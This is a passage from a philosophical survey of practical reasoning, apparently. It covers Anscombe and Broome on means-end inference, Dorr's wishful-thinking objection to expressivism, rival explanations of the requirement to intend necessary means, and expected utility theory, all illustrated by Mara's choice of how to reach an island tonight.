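A further end can also overturn a conclusion that Kenny's logic allowed. Suppose Mara also intends to be at work by eight tomorrow, and then learns that the first boat back leaves at nine. Taking the ferry tonight was satisfactory relative to her first end, but it isn't satisfactory relative to both. In deduction, by contrast, whatever follows from two premises still follows when a third is added. Peter Geach emphasised this contrast in his 1966 reply to Kenny. An opponent can defeat practical reasoning by producing another fiat that the reasoner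 has to accept. Anscombe's best-known example can be defeated in the same way. A man over sixty reasons that vitamin X is good for men of his age, that pigs' tripe is full of it, and that here is some tripe, so he will have some. Eating the tripe might still not be good for him, since he may be a vegetarian or already full.

I do not count this against Kenny, since choosing a course of action really is open to defeat by other things one cares about.

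This does stretch the word "valid" somewhat, though. Joseph Raz holds that, for every rule of valid argument, someone who relies on the premises but refuses the conclusion shows some defect. But if Mara could take either the ferry or the taxi, and takes the ferry, her refusing the taxi shows no defect.

### Contents marked as intended or believed

Broome confines his basic account to necessary means, and looks at how a reasoner gets from some attitudes to others. Spielthenner (2013), in *On Normative Practical Reasoning*, borrows his terms for these attitudes: the reasoner begins in "premise-states" and arrives at a "conclusion-state". In reasoning, she operates on the contents of these states, and each content carries a mark for the kind of attitude she has to it. Mara's reasoning then looks like this:

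- I am on the island tonight. (*intended*)
- I am on the island tonight only if I book the last ferry. (*believed*)
- So, I book the last ferry. (*intended*)

All three contents can be true or false, so the first two can entail the third in the ordinary way. The marks show that Mara ends up intending to book rather than predicting that she will.

Entailment between the contents is not enough to make the reasoning correct. Suppose that the last ferry also carries the island's bread. Mara believes that she will be on the island tonight only if there is fresh bread there tomorrow, because neither she nor the bread can get across unless the ferry sails. If entailment were enough, she could correctly reason from her intention and this belief to an intention that there be fresh bread.

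Broome's rule, as Small sets it out, excludes such cases by requiring two beliefs. The reasoner must believe that if the means did not come about, its absence would be the reason the end did not come about. The bread fails this test, since a lack of bread would not keep Mara off the island. She must also believe that the means is up to her, so that if she did not now intend it, her not intending it would be the reason it did not come about. The ferry's sailing passes the first test but fails the second. Booking passes both, so Mara can correctly reason to an intention to book.

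The correctness of Mara's reasoning depends on more than the contents of her attitudes. Broome grounds his rule in a separate requirement of rationality, which has to explain why an intention is the right attitude for her to end with. Giving her the rule as an extra premise would not help, because she would then need another rule for applying it, as Lewis Carroll's story about a tortoise illustrates.

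### Anscombe on the use of premises

Anscombe complained in *Intention* that philosophers usually took practical reasoning to be ordinary reasoning with a conclusion such as "I ought to do such-and-such". An example from Spielthenner helps show what is wrong with this. Someone believes that Catholics have an obligation to go to church on Sundays and that today is Sunday, and infers that Catholics have an obligation to go today. If he means only that the Church has such a rule, the inference is valid, but he has learned only a fact about the rule and may have no desire for anyone to go.

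For Anscombe, practical reasoning concludes in an action, and the premises show the point of doing it. She denied that wanting the end is one of the premises. A farmer who wants a Jersey cow reasons "They have good Jersey cows in the Hereford market, so I'll go there", and does not need to add "I want a Jersey cow". A person's wants can still be among the facts she reasons from. In a case Anscombe credits to Anselm Müller, a woman sees a psychiatrist because she wants to kill her parents. She reasons from that want, but her end is to be rid of the trouble.

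Broome can agree with this much, since the first line of Mara's reasoning is "I am on the island tonight" and not "I intend to be on the island tonight". He and Anscombe differ over whether the reasoning ends in an intention or an action, and over what makes it good. In an essay she wrote in 1974, Anscombe argued that the same considerations can serve both practical and theoretical reasoning. Take these two:

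- If Mara books the last ferry, she will have a place on it.
- If she has a place on it, she will be on the island tonight.

Mara's brother hears that she has booked, and concludes that she will be on the island. Mara starts from the end of being on the island, and books. They use the same considerations, with the same logical relations between them, for different purposes. Small compares this to one road between Thebes and Athens that people can travel in either direction. Kenny later accepted that one logic serves both kinds of reasoning. Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, also holds that practical reasoning needs no special logical principles, only the standard ones for assertions.

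This is the most convincing answer to Jørgensen's dilemma because it doesn't require intentions to have a substitute for truth. The considerations about the ferry are true or false, and ordinary logic determines what follows from them. Mara has a use for these considerations because of her end.

Small thinks, however, that the use of practical reasoning shapes its form more than Anscombe recognised. In elementary logic, "If I steal a car, Hume died in 1776" is true because Hume did die in 1776. But nobody could steal a car as a way of making Hume die in 1776, since we can only aim at what our actions might still affect. Even among things we can affect, a sufficient condition need not be a means. Booking the ferry and sinking the water taxi is sufficient for booking the ferry, but it is not a way of booking it. Small therefore suggests that Mara's thought is really "Booking is a way of getting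 to the island", and that "is a way of" works as a special, practical kind of "if". This rules out the bad inferences, but it relies on the notion of a means, so it cannot provide an independent test of what counts as one.

The philosopher Anthony Price doubts that such reasoning is a matter of logic, because a logical inference should also work in reverse. Someone might reason, "I won't have a hangover, so I won't drink five double whiskies." Reversed, this becomes "I will drink five double whiskies, so I will have a hangover", which leads to a consequence of drinking, not a means. Small replies that giving up an end is different from adopting the opposite end. The drinker may have to stop aiming to avoid a hangover, but he need not start aiming to have one. Ross draws a related distinction between rejecting something and accepting its opposite. He argues that the two are equivalent for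 statements but not for directives. Likewise, Mara can give up her intention to be on the island without intending to stay away from it.

### From an attitude to a belief

Mara's reasoning starts from an intention and ends in one. If expressivists are right about moral judgments, some reasoning starts from a similar attitude and ends in a belief about the world. In *Non-cognitivism and wishful thinking*, Dorr (2002) argues that expressivists cannot explain how such reasoning could be rational.

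His example is a man called Edgar, who has learned from reliable sources that if lying is wrong, liars will be punished in the afterlife. At first Edgar thinks lying is not wrong and has no opinion about what happens to liars. Then he reads some moral philosophy, comes to accept for good reasons that lying is wrong, and concludes that liars will be punished. He seems rational. But according to expressivists, to accept that lying is wrong is to have a desire-like attitude, such as disapproval of lying. If they are right, Edgar has changed his mind about the afterlife because his desires changed, much as someone might become convinced that tomorrow will be sunny because she has started to want a picnic.

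Expressivists already faced a different difficulty about such arguments, the Frege–Geach problem. Someone who says "*If* lying is wrong, liars will be punished" is not expressing disapproval of lying, so expressivists have to explain what "lying is wrong" means in that sentence and why Edgar's argument is still valid. Dorr's objection applies even if they succeed. Schroeder (2009) explains in *How not to avoid wishful thinking* that a valid argument commits anyone who accepts its premises to its conclusion, but the rational response may be to give up a premise. Dorr asks how Edgar can be justified in coming to believe the conclusion. Schroeder illustrates the difference with expressivism about probability, the view that thinking something is 60% likely is just being 60% confident of it. That view also faces the Frege–Geach problem, but basing a belief on one's degree of confidence in something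 else is not wishful thinking.

One way out is to find Edgar ordinary evidence for his conclusion. David Enoch suggests that when Edgar comes to disapprove of lying, he can notice this and use it as evidence. Suppose Edgar believes that liars will be punished if lying is wrong because, in every case he knows of, people who do wrong are punished. Enoch thinks Edgar must then have equally good evidence that people are punished for whatever *he disapproves of*. Schroeder objects that Edgar can be mistaken about his own attitudes. A trusted psychotherapist might have persuaded him that he disapproves of pornography when he doesn't. If he also believes that people who view it are not punished, he has evidence against the generalisation about his disapproval but none against the one about wrongness. The same reasoning would also seem to justify anyone in thinking that an action is wrong exactly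 when he disapproves of it.

James Lenman looks instead to Edgar's grounds for his moral view. In Lenman's example, someone believes that Derek never breaks the Ten Commandments, and that all and only breaches of them are wrong. She infers that if looking at a woman lustfully is wrong, Derek never does it. She also believes that looking lustfully breaches the commandments, so she concludes that it is wrong, and therefore that Derek never does it. She uses a moral premise, but her conclusion already follows from her factual beliefs that Derek never breaks the commandments and that looking lustfully breaks them. Lenman claims that anyone without a factual argument of this kind would be irrational to accept the conclusion.

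Schroeder agrees that Lenman's solution works for this example, but not that every rational case is like it. We don't usually demand a second, independent argument before letting someone accept the conclusion of the first, and if we always did, the demand would never end. Lenman's claim would be true if people could justify a moral view only by deriving it from a completely general theory of which actions are wrong, but few people have such a theory. Patterson (2023), in *Avoid Avoiding the Wishful Thinking Problem*, adds that having good reasons for a belief is different from holding it *because of* them. Even if a factual argument is available to Edgar, he may never think of it, and he still seems rational in relying on the moral one.

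A more promising reply is that Edgar is not guilty of wishful thinking even if he has no other evidence. Schroeder points out that in ordinary wishful thinking, someone believes something because she wants it to be true. The would-be picnicker, for example, expects sunshine because she wants it. Edgar disapproves of lying, but he need not want liars to be punished, and he might dread his conclusion. Hengst (2022), in *Expressing Moral Belief*, likewise argues that basing a factual belief on a desire-like state can be justified under certain conditions.

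For this reply to work, expressivists would have to say what it is to accept the premise "If lying is wrong, liars will be punished". That premise connects Edgar's disapproval with a fact about the afterlife, and it is all that distinguishes him from someone who lets his feelings about lying determine his beliefs at random. Schroeder finds it very puzzling what state of mind could make this connection. So this solution to Dorr's problem depends on first solving the Frege–Geach problem, even though the two problems are distinct.

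Mara does not face Dorr's problem, because she isn't using her intention as a reason to believe anything about the world. She believes on ordinary evidence that she needs the ferry, and her reasoning changes what she intends to do. She intends to be on the island tonight and believes that she will be there only if the ferry sails. If she instead concluded from this that the ferry *will* sail, she would be thinking wishfully, even though the contents form a valid argument.

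Philosophers who think that intending to do something is believing that one will do it must also explain why Mara cannot infer from her intention that the ferry will sail. On their view, she already believes that she will be on the island, and this belief, together with her belief about the ferry, entails that the ferry will sail. They can reply that she is justified in believing that she will be on the island only if she already has grounds for expecting the ferry to sail, so she cannot use the first belief to acquire those grounds.

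## The requirement to intend the means, and what explains it

Suppose Mara never completes her reasoning. She intends to be on the island tonight and believes that she will be there only if she now intends to book the last ferry, but she does not intend to book. Nobody has to draw every correct inference, so she isn't irrational merely because she could have reasoned her way to the intention. If she is irrational, she must be breaking some requirement. Philosophers have found this requirement hard to state, and they disagree about what gives it authority, if anything does.

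### Which means must one intend?

Intending an end without intending a means to it is irrational only if the person believes that the means is *necessary*. Believing that it is a means is not enough, because Mara can refuse the water taxi without any fault when the ferry would do as well.

Even that is not enough, because the agent must also believe that *intending* the means is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dentist who intends to remove a tooth and believes that she cannot do so without causing pain. She need not intend to cause pain, because she may believe that she will remove the tooth whether she intends the pain or not. She presumably doesn't believe this about using her instruments, so she would be irrational not to intend to use them. Annoying her employer is, for Mara, like causing pain is for the dentist: she need not intend it, even if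 it is certain to happen.

Timing matters too. A new doctoral student may believe that she will get her degree only if, years from now, she intends to submit the final paperwork. She doesn't intend this yet, but she isn't irrational if she trusts herself to form the intention later. She would be irrational only if she believed that she had to intend it *now*. With these qualifications, means-end coherence rules out having all of the following at once:

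- an intention to achieve an end
- a belief that one will achieve it only if one now intends a certain means
- no intention to take that means

Raz concludes that people may rarely have the chance to be incoherent in this way, since they can usually put off intending the means. Mara can't put it off, because bookings are about to close.

The requirement could be stated more precisely still. Brunero points out in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* that people need time to adjust their attitudes, so someone who has just learned that she must register for a race should get a short grace period. Certainty raises another difficulty. Suppose I believe that I will arrive on time only if I steal my neighbour's car, which I am unwilling to do, but I also think there is a very small chance that I could make it by bicycle. Perhaps I can still rationally intend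 to arrive on time, or perhaps arriving on time can be my goal but not something I intend.

The requirement applies to intentions because desires commit us to much less. Wallace (2001) observes in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* that there is no genuine requirement to take the necessary means to an end one merely happens to desire. Mara may want to hear the concert in town without intending to buy a ticket. Sergio Tenenbaum starts from intentional actions rather than intentions, and extends instrumental rationality to sufficient means. Brunero objects that someone can decide to swim in tomorrow's race, know that registration is about to close, and irrationally fail to intend to register, before she has done anything towards swimming. Tenenbaum could reply that the action began with her decision and is now in a gap, just as someone baking a cake may stop to check on the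 cat. But if the swimmer never does anything more, there seems to be no action for the gap to be part of.

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts that the requirement is about means. Someone who intends to respect a friend's privacy may conclude that she will knock before entering his room. Knocking is what respecting his privacy amounts to on this occasion, not a way of bringing about more respect for it. Sylvan thinks that relations of this kind, between what we do and what we value, can replace instrumental requirements altogether. The example shows that the requirement covers more than tools and causes, because it applies whenever someone believes that carrying out one intention depends on having another. It is less clear that we can do without the requirement, since Mara's failure to book looks irrational whatever value she sees in the trip.

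### The tyrant and the scope of the requirement

A requirement that links several attitudes can take two forms:

- *Narrow scope:* If you have the end and the belief, rationality requires you to intend the means.
- *Wide scope:* Rationality requires that, if you have the end and the belief, you intend the means.

When Schroeder, in *Instrumental Mythology*, writes the corresponding claims about reasons in symbols, they differ only in whether the operator stands before the whole conditional or only before its second half. This small difference matters in the case of a tyrant who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he now intends to kill his rival. By modus ponens, the narrow form implies that rationality requires him to intend the murder. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then he *ought* to intend it, merely because he has a wicked end and a belief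 about how to achieve it.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and it arises for beliefs as well as intentions. Broome points out that if beliefs could give us reasons to believe whatever they entail, every belief would support itself, since every proposition entails itself.

The wide form doesn't imply that the tyrant is required to intend the murder. The law requires that if you drive, you have a licence. It doesn't follow that the law requires everyone who drives to get a licence, since they could stop driving instead. Likewise, the tyrant could satisfy the wide requirement by giving up his intention to stay in power. We can also state the wide form as a ban on having the end and the belief while lacking the intention. This wording has the advantage of not depending on how "if" works in English.

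One could instead keep the narrow form and deny that people always ought to do what rationality requires. The bootstrapping problem therefore refutes the narrow form only if rationality has authority over what we ought to do, and Kolodny takes the problem as a reason to doubt that it does.

The wide form also has critics, who complain that it treats every way of becoming coherent alike, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*. Mara could become coherent by intending to book, giving up the trip, or no longer believing that she needs the ferry. But it would hardly be rational to give up a well-supported belief just because she does not intend to book. Even giving up the trip can look more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

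Defenders of the wide form can reply that it only describes which combinations of attitudes are incoherent, and that a separate rule can forbid basing certain attitudes on others. This seems right, because we need such a rule anyway. If Mara doesn't feel like booking the ferry and so stops believing that she needs it, that is wishful thinking, whether or not it makes her coherent.

Ends that someone cannot give up are harder to deal with. Lee (2025), in *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, discusses Kieran Setiya's example of a man who intends to smoke and believes that he must buy cigarettes to do so, but does not intend to buy any. He is psychologically unable to change the intention or the belief, so he can become coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to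 do, then it seems he ought to intend to buy them. By the same reasoning, if the tyrant could not change his intention or his belief, he ought to intend the murder.

Lee replies that the smoker can deny that he ought to smoke, and so deny that he ought to buy cigarettes. But Setiya's argument assumes only that the smoker ought to be coherent, not that he ought to smoke. Lee also suggests that it may be more reasonable for the smoker to remain incoherent than to smoke, because smoking harms his health. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the view Lee defends, that people *always* ought to be coherent.

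Another reply is to reject the principle that we ought to take the necessary means to what we ought to do. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and can do so only by accepting the invitation. If he accepts, though, he will very probably never write the review. Many people think he ought to decline so that someone more reliable can be asked. If they are right, the principle is false. But if he ought both to write the review and to decline, he cannot do everything he ought to do.

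Raz raises a problem that does not depend on unalterable ends. He thinks people have reason to do whatever will bring them into conformity with their reasons. If the tyrant has a reason to be coherent, then intending the murder would bring him into conformity with it, so he has a reason to intend the murder. Broome answers that Raz's principle proves too much. A hungry man has a reason to relieve his hunger, and killing himself would relieve it, but he seems to have no reason at all to kill himself. Raz can say that the man does have such a reason, and that mentioning it sounds odd only because other reasons vastly outweigh it. As Schroeder notes, we could then say the same about the tyrant's reason to intend the murder. So Raz's argument gives us little ground for rejecting the wide form, whether or not his principle is true.

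Way argues in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that three serious objections to the wide form depend on an assumption about which reasons explain the requirement. So we need to know why coherence is required before we can fully assess the wide form.

### Consistency among beliefs

An explanation should account for why someone who is incoherent always seems to have gone wrong in some way, even if her end is trivial. It should also account for why she seems to have put something right when she becomes coherent, even if she does so by adopting the means to a terrible end.

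Cognitivists about instrumental reason think that the mistake lies in the person's beliefs. In its strongest version, their view is that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. Given Mara's intention and her belief about the ferry, she then believes the first two of these claims:

1. I will be on the island tonight.
2. I will be on the island tonight only if I now intend to book the last ferry.
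3. So, I now intend to book the last ferry.

The first two claims entail the third. Cognitivists add that rationality requires people to believe what follows from their beliefs by modus ponens, a rule known as closure. So Mara must either come to believe (3) or give up (1) or (2). If she gives up (1), she no longer intends to be on the island, because on this view she cannot intend it without believing (1). If she gives up (2), she no longer believes that she needs to intend the means. Either way, she is no longer incoherent.

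But coming to believe (3) helps Mara only if (3) is true. Michael Bratman objects that people can be wrong about what they intend. Mara might remember deciding to book but forget that she later changed her mind. Her three beliefs would then be coherent, but she still would not intend to book. Setiya replies that false beliefs about one's own intentions are irrational. But having a false belief does not usually make someone incoherent, so cognitivists have to explain why it should do so here.

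Bratman also denies that we always believe we will do what we intend. The forgetful person, for example, intends to mail the bills but doesn't believe that he will. Yet if he also believes that he must now intend to take a route past a postbox, and doesn't intend to, he is as incoherent as Mara.

Some cognitivists therefore assume less. Wallace claims only that whoever intends to do something believes it is *possible* that she will do it. Suppose Mara intends to be on the island, but knows that she does not intend to book and believes that it is impossible for her to be there without that intention. She should then conclude that it is impossible for her to be there. But because she intends to be there, she also believes that it is possible, so she would contradict herself. Wallace's claim allows for the forgetful person, who may well think it possible that he will mail the bills. However,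 the argument still assumes that Mara knows what she does not intend. Bratman adds that it cannot explain why people should not have contradictory intentions. "It is possible that I will go" and "It is possible that I will not go" are consistent, but intending to go and intending not to go is irrational.

On the weakest version, someone who intends to do something merely does not believe that she will *fail* to do it. Mara knows that she doesn't intend to book, and that she will not be on the island unless she does. If she should treat these like any other beliefs, she should conclude from them that she will not be there, which on this version means giving up her intention to be there. But she could just as rationally have resolved the conflict by deciding to book, since whether she intends to book is something she can change by making up her mind, and not something she can only find out,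 as with most beliefs.

Cognitivism traces the incoherence to the person's beliefs, so it needs every end to come with a truth-apt state, or at least to exclude one, though it does not imply that intentions are beliefs. It also assumes that beliefs should be consistent and closed under modus ponens. Raz questions whether inconsistency always calls for a change of mind, since logical paradoxes can leave us with inconsistent beliefs when there is no particular one we ought to give up.

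### A guaranteed breach of some other reason

Kolodny and Benjamin Kiesewetter think that coherence need not matter in itself. In their view, whenever someone is incoherent, her reasons already count against one of her attitudes, or against her lack of one. The tyrant, for example, ought not to intend to stay in power by such means. If something like this were true of everyone who is incoherent, we could explain what is wrong with incoherence without a special requirement to be coherent. This explanation would work even if ends were neither true nor false, as long as there were reasons for and against them.

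The difficulty arises with ends that are merely permissible. Suppose Mara's reasons allow her either to visit the island or to stay at home. Then she is permitted to intend to go and also permitted not to intend to book, and her belief about the ferry is well supported. Each of these is acceptable on its own, but the three together are incoherent.

Some philosophers answer that forming an intention changes one's reasons. Once Mara intends to go, she has a reason to book that she did not have before. But if intentions create reasons so easily, it is hard to see why the tyrant's intention doesn't create one too. According to White's *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* (2020), theories that let intentions supply reasons directly face the bootstrapping objection, while theories that derive reasons for the means only from the reasons for the end have trouble when someone has several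 permissible options.

Perhaps we should look at Mara's intentions together, as an argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. As long as Mara does not intend to book, she ought to believe that she will not reach the island, so there is no point in intending to reach it. A pointless intention also has drawbacks, so it would be better for her to have neither intention than to intend the end without the means. Kiesewetter similarly argues that people who keep intentions they will not carry out are liable to waste resources. Mara, for example, might pack a bag or turn down an invitation for the evening.

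This is a sensible reason not to have idle intentions, but it may not apply in every case. Lee retells Brunero's story of Professor Henri Liable, who plans to get a new course certified and knows that he must contact the administrators, but doesn't intend to contact them. His head of department reliably detects people's intentions. Henri benefits from his incoherence, because his plan wins her goodwill, while his lack of any intention to contact the administrators makes her less likely to burden him with future work.

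Benefits of this sort come from having an intention and not from doing what one intends, so one could reply that they are not genuine reasons for the intention. But the waste that Kiesewetter describes also comes from having an intention. If that waste counts as a reason, it is hard to see why Henri's benefits should not.

The explanation also has trouble with people who become coherent by giving up an end they ought to keep. Suppose Mara's brother is seriously ill and she ought to go to him, but instead of booking, she gives up the trip. She has not done what her reasons required, but she is no longer incoherent. If her only fault was failing to respond to her reasons for booking, it is unclear what she has put right.

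### Self-governance, transparency and the "myth"

Bratman thinks that we have a reason to be coherent as such, because we have a reason to govern our own lives and being coherent is part of doing so. On his view, each instance of means-end incoherence is a failure of self-governance, so this reason applies on every occasion. The fact that coherent people tend to do better would not be enough to show this, since a reason to have a good habit need not be a reason to exercise it every time. Bratman also doesn't need ends to be capable of being true or false, since an intention can help people govern themselves by guiding what they do, even if it doesn't describe anything.

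Bratman also answers the case of the smoker. On his view, someone who cannot give up an end is not governing himself in that part of his life, so he has no reason there to be coherent. Brunero replies with a smoker whom another person is secretly watching. If the smoker decided to quit, this person would make the decision ineffective. But the smoker reflects and decides to carry on, so nobody interferes. He could not have given up smoking, yet he seems to be governing himself. If so, he has Bratman's reason to be coherent, and Bratman may again face the argument that the smoker ought to buy cigarettes.

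Even without this difficulty, a reason to govern oneself does not fully explain a *requirement*, because other reasons can outweigh it. Even if Mara had a better reason to be incoherent, her incoherence would still seem irrational. Bratman accepts that the rational requirement applies even when the reason disappears, so something else has to explain the requirement.

Kolodny's transparency account is meant to explain why coherence seems to have authority when it does not. Suppose a friend tells Mara, "You're being irrational." According to Kolodny, the friend is pointing out that, as she sees it, she already has reason to change something; he is not giving her a new reason. If Mara thinks about it, she will form a view about which attitude to revise, and the demand to be coherent will feel authoritative because she takes that view to be correct. But her view may be wrong, just as the tyrant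 may wrongly think that he has decisive reason to intend the murder.

This fits the way many people resolve a conflict in their plans. According to Daoust (2023), in *Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles*, Kolodny holds that coherence has no place in good deliberation, where we should care only about our reasons and evidence. On this view, Mara would think about her brother and the ferry, not about whether her attitudes are coherent. Alex Worsnip disagrees, and thinks we have reason to treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits when we deliberate. Mara could then rule out going without booking before deciding whether the trip was worthwhile.

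A further problem for Kolodny is that people can become coherent by acting against their own judgment. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and believes that she can do so only if she intends to poison the office coffee. She knows that she ought to give up the plan, but instead she comes to intend to poison the coffee. This is the opposite of what she thinks she has reason to do. If incoherence mattered only because it went against one's own judgment, she would have put nothing right, yet her intentions and beliefs now fit together.

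Raz, who calls the requirement a myth, accepts that incoherence can show that someone's capacities as an agent are not working well. Saying so doesn't imply that she has any reason to be coherent on this occasion, just as saying that someone's eyesight is poor doesn't imply that she ought to see better. Critics reply that incoherence seems to call for a response in a way that poor eyesight does not. When Mara notices that she intends to go but doesn't intend to book, she feels some pressure to change her mind about one or the other.

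### Attitudes that cannot all succeed

Brunero explains this pressure by what intentions are. According to Lee, Brunero argued in 2020 that each kind of attitude has a "job description", much as the liver has the job of filtering blood. A belief's job is to represent things correctly, and an intention's job is to control effectively what we do. If Mara is incoherent, at least one of her attitudes must fail at its job, because either her belief about the ferry is false or she will not reach the island. Intending to go, unlike wishing to, partly consists in feeling pressure to intend the means one believes necessary.

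Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, turn this idea into a general definition. They begin with a "psychological profile", a partial description of someone's attitudes at a given time, which may include attitudes that she lacks. A profile is coherent if there is a logically possible world in which two conditions hold:

1. Every attitude in the profile succeeds, so that the beliefs are true and the person carries out the intentions.
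2. The profile still correctly describes her.

There are possible worlds in which Mara reaches the island and her belief about the ferry is true. But in all of them she now intends to book, so none of them matches her actual profile, which includes not intending to book. The definition also explains why the belief has to be about intending the means *now*. The doctoral student's profile is coherent because, in some possible world, she gets her degree and submits the paperwork on time but does not yet intend to submit it.

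The second condition deals with attitudes a person lacks. Mara's missing intention cannot fail, because she doesn't have it. Brunero had suggested, for a similar case about beliefs, that we consider the mechanisms that produce attitudes. Fullhart and Martinez object that incoherence gives such a mechanism a job to do, namely to form the missing attitude or remove one of the others, and doesn't prevent the mechanism from doing it.

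This approach suits ends that are neither true nor false, because it requires only that an intention have a condition under which it succeeds, and an intention has one even if it is not a claim about anything. Unlike cognitivists, we do not have to find a belief that accompanies every intention. Nor do we need to know whether there are reasons for the end. Mara's attitudes cannot all succeed even if her trip is optional, and the same is true of the tyrant's. The approach also explains what Mara puts right if she becomes coherent in any of the three ways, since her attitudes then no longer guarantee that at least one of them will fail.

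The idea resembles the logic of satisfaction, on which "Post the letter or burn it" follows from "Post the letter". But it does not require someone who intends to post a letter to intend to post it or burn it, because she can succeed in everything she intends without that further intention. The definition is a test for combinations of attitudes and does not determine which further intentions to infer.

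This account of coherence has an awkward consequence for cognitivists. Suppose someone believes that p and that if p then q, but has no belief about q. Her beliefs are coherent, because both could be true while she still had no belief about q. Fullhart and Martinez think she becomes incoherent only if she also cares whether q is true. If they are right, closure, the requirement to believe what follows from one's beliefs, depends partly on what people want. Cognitivists are then trying to derive a practical requirement from a rule that is not purely theoretical.

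Some familiar kinds of irrationality do not easily fit the definition. Mara may believe she ought to stay with her sick friend but intend to take the ferry. She can be right that she ought to stay even if she goes, so her belief and intention can both succeed. Fullhart and Martinez suggest that this combination may not be incoherent, even if it always involves some failure to respond to reasons. Alternatively, if judging that one ought to do something includes intending to do it, Mara has conflicting intentions.

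Desires cause the opposite problem, because conflicting desires cannot both succeed, yet having them is not irrational. Fullhart and Martinez reply that someone may want to stay at a party to have fun and want to leave to be well rested. She can consistently want both fun and rest, and believe that staying is usually good for fun and leaving is usually good for rest. This reply works less well for someone who wants each of two incompatible things for its own sake.

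Wooram Lee, in *Coherence as the Possibility of Joint Success*, presents such difficulties as a dilemma. If we use the standard conditions for success, the approach has counterexamples, but if we change the conditions to avoid them, it no longer explains some central cases of incoherence. Lee proposes instead that attitudes are incoherent if they cannot all fulfil their functional roles, a view he has also put in terms of their "primary and secondary functional goals". Since desires and intentions have different roles, this might explain why conflicting intentions are irrational but conflicting desires are not. The explanation would depend heavily on how we specified the roles, and it would be circular if we said that the role of intentions is to make people coherent.

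One might still ask why Mara should care whether her attitudes can all succeed. Brunero denies that this gives her any reason to be coherent. Byeong Lee finds that unsatisfactory, because calling people irrational criticises them, and they are entitled to ask what justifies the criticism. He answers that incoherent people break a valid rule of practical reasoning. He also argues that the premises of such reasoning, if justified, give a person a reason to intend the means.

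That proviso makes Lee's conclusion much weaker. If Mara is justified in going to the island, she has a reason to intend to book, but she would have that reason even without a requirement to be coherent. The tyrant is not justified in intending to stay in power, so Lee's argument does not show that he has a reason to intend the murder. Lee could say that the tyrant still has a reason to avoid criticism for being incoherent. But he would deserve far more criticism for intending to kill someone, and he could avoid both criticisms by giving up his end.

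## Preferences, expected utility and whether desires could be beliefs

Means-end coherence is a requirement on intentions that applies when someone has settled on an end and believes she knows what achieving it requires. Often people have several ends, care more about some than others, and can't be sure which means will work. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose in such cases. It uses preferences, which can be stronger or weaker, instead of intentions.

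### The ferry and the rowing boat

Suppose Mara can now use a rowing boat, so she no longer needs the ferry. She would rather arrive dry than wet, and rather arrive wet than stay at home. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly she prefers it. Let arriving dry have a utility of 1, arriving wet 0.6, and staying at home 0. The ferry would keep her dry, but it has only a 0.5 probability of running. If she rows, she has a 0.9 probability of getting across, but she will be wet. If the method she chooses fails, she stays at home.

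To find an option's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

- Ferry: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5
- Rowing: (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.54

According to the theory, Mara should row. But suppose she minds getting wet a little more, so that arriving wet is worth only 0.5. The expected utility of rowing is then 0.45, and she should take the ferry. Her beliefs about the weather, the ferry and the boat are the same in both cases, and only her attitude to getting wet differs.

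Gallow proves a general version of this point in *Instrumental Divergence*, representing an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world might be. For any two options whose expected consequences differ, each is the more rational one under infinitely many possible desires. When there are more than two options, beliefs alone can still rule some things out. If Mara tosses a coin to decide between the ferry and the boat, the toss's expected utility is halfway between theirs, or 0.52 with the original numbers. Unless she cares about the toss itself, no utilities could make tossing the coin better than both.

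The figure of 0.6 means that Mara is indifferent between arriving wet for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of arriving dry and a 0.4 chance of staying at home. It does not measure a feeling. The choice of 0 and 1 for the ends of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for a thermometer. If we multiply all her utilities by 10 and add 5, the ferry scores 10 and rowing 10.4, so she should still row. The statement that Mara has these utilities is true or false because it describes her preferences, but the preferences themselves are no more true or false than her intention to be on the island.

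### What the axioms require

We can assign Mara utilities only if her preferences are sufficiently orderly. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, describes the core of the subject as a set of theorems connecting rational preferences to functions with a certain structure. The best-known theorem, proved by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, uses four axioms about preferences among gambles:

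- *Completeness:* Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity:* If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Continuity:* If she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- *Independence:* If she prefers A to B, she prefers a gamble that might give her A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give her B.

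Anyone who satisfies all four ranks her options as if she were maximizing expected utility. She need not calculate it, and utility is not a further thing she wants.

None of the axioms mentions what the agent prefers, so the madman who wants a nuclear war could satisfy them all. But decision theory does more than tell people how to pursue their ends. *Can a Humean be moderate?* distinguishes two sorts of constraint that moderate Humeans accept, and only the first concerns means. It makes it irrational to prefer act B to act A if you prefer the result of A and don't otherwise care which of the two you do. The second sort is consistency, which includes transitivity.

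Transitivity applies to preferences among things people want for their own sake as much as to preferences among means. Suppose Mara prefers an evening with her brother to a concert, a concert to an evening alone, and an evening alone to an evening with her brother, and wants each only for its own sake. She has not neglected or misjudged any means, so if she is irrational, it is because of how her final ends combine. Anyone who accepts transitivity has therefore given up the strict claim that incoherence about means is the only practical irrationality.

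Do the axioms deserve this authority? Morris and Ripstein say in *Practical Reason and Preference* that completeness ensures that the agent can compare all the alternatives, and transitivity ensures that at least one ranks highest. Completeness is the more doubtful of the two as a requirement of coherence. Someone who cannot say whether she would rather see her brother or hear a great singer's last concert lacks a preference, but her attitudes do not clash. A cycle of preferences seems worse, because whichever evening Mara chooses, she prefers another.

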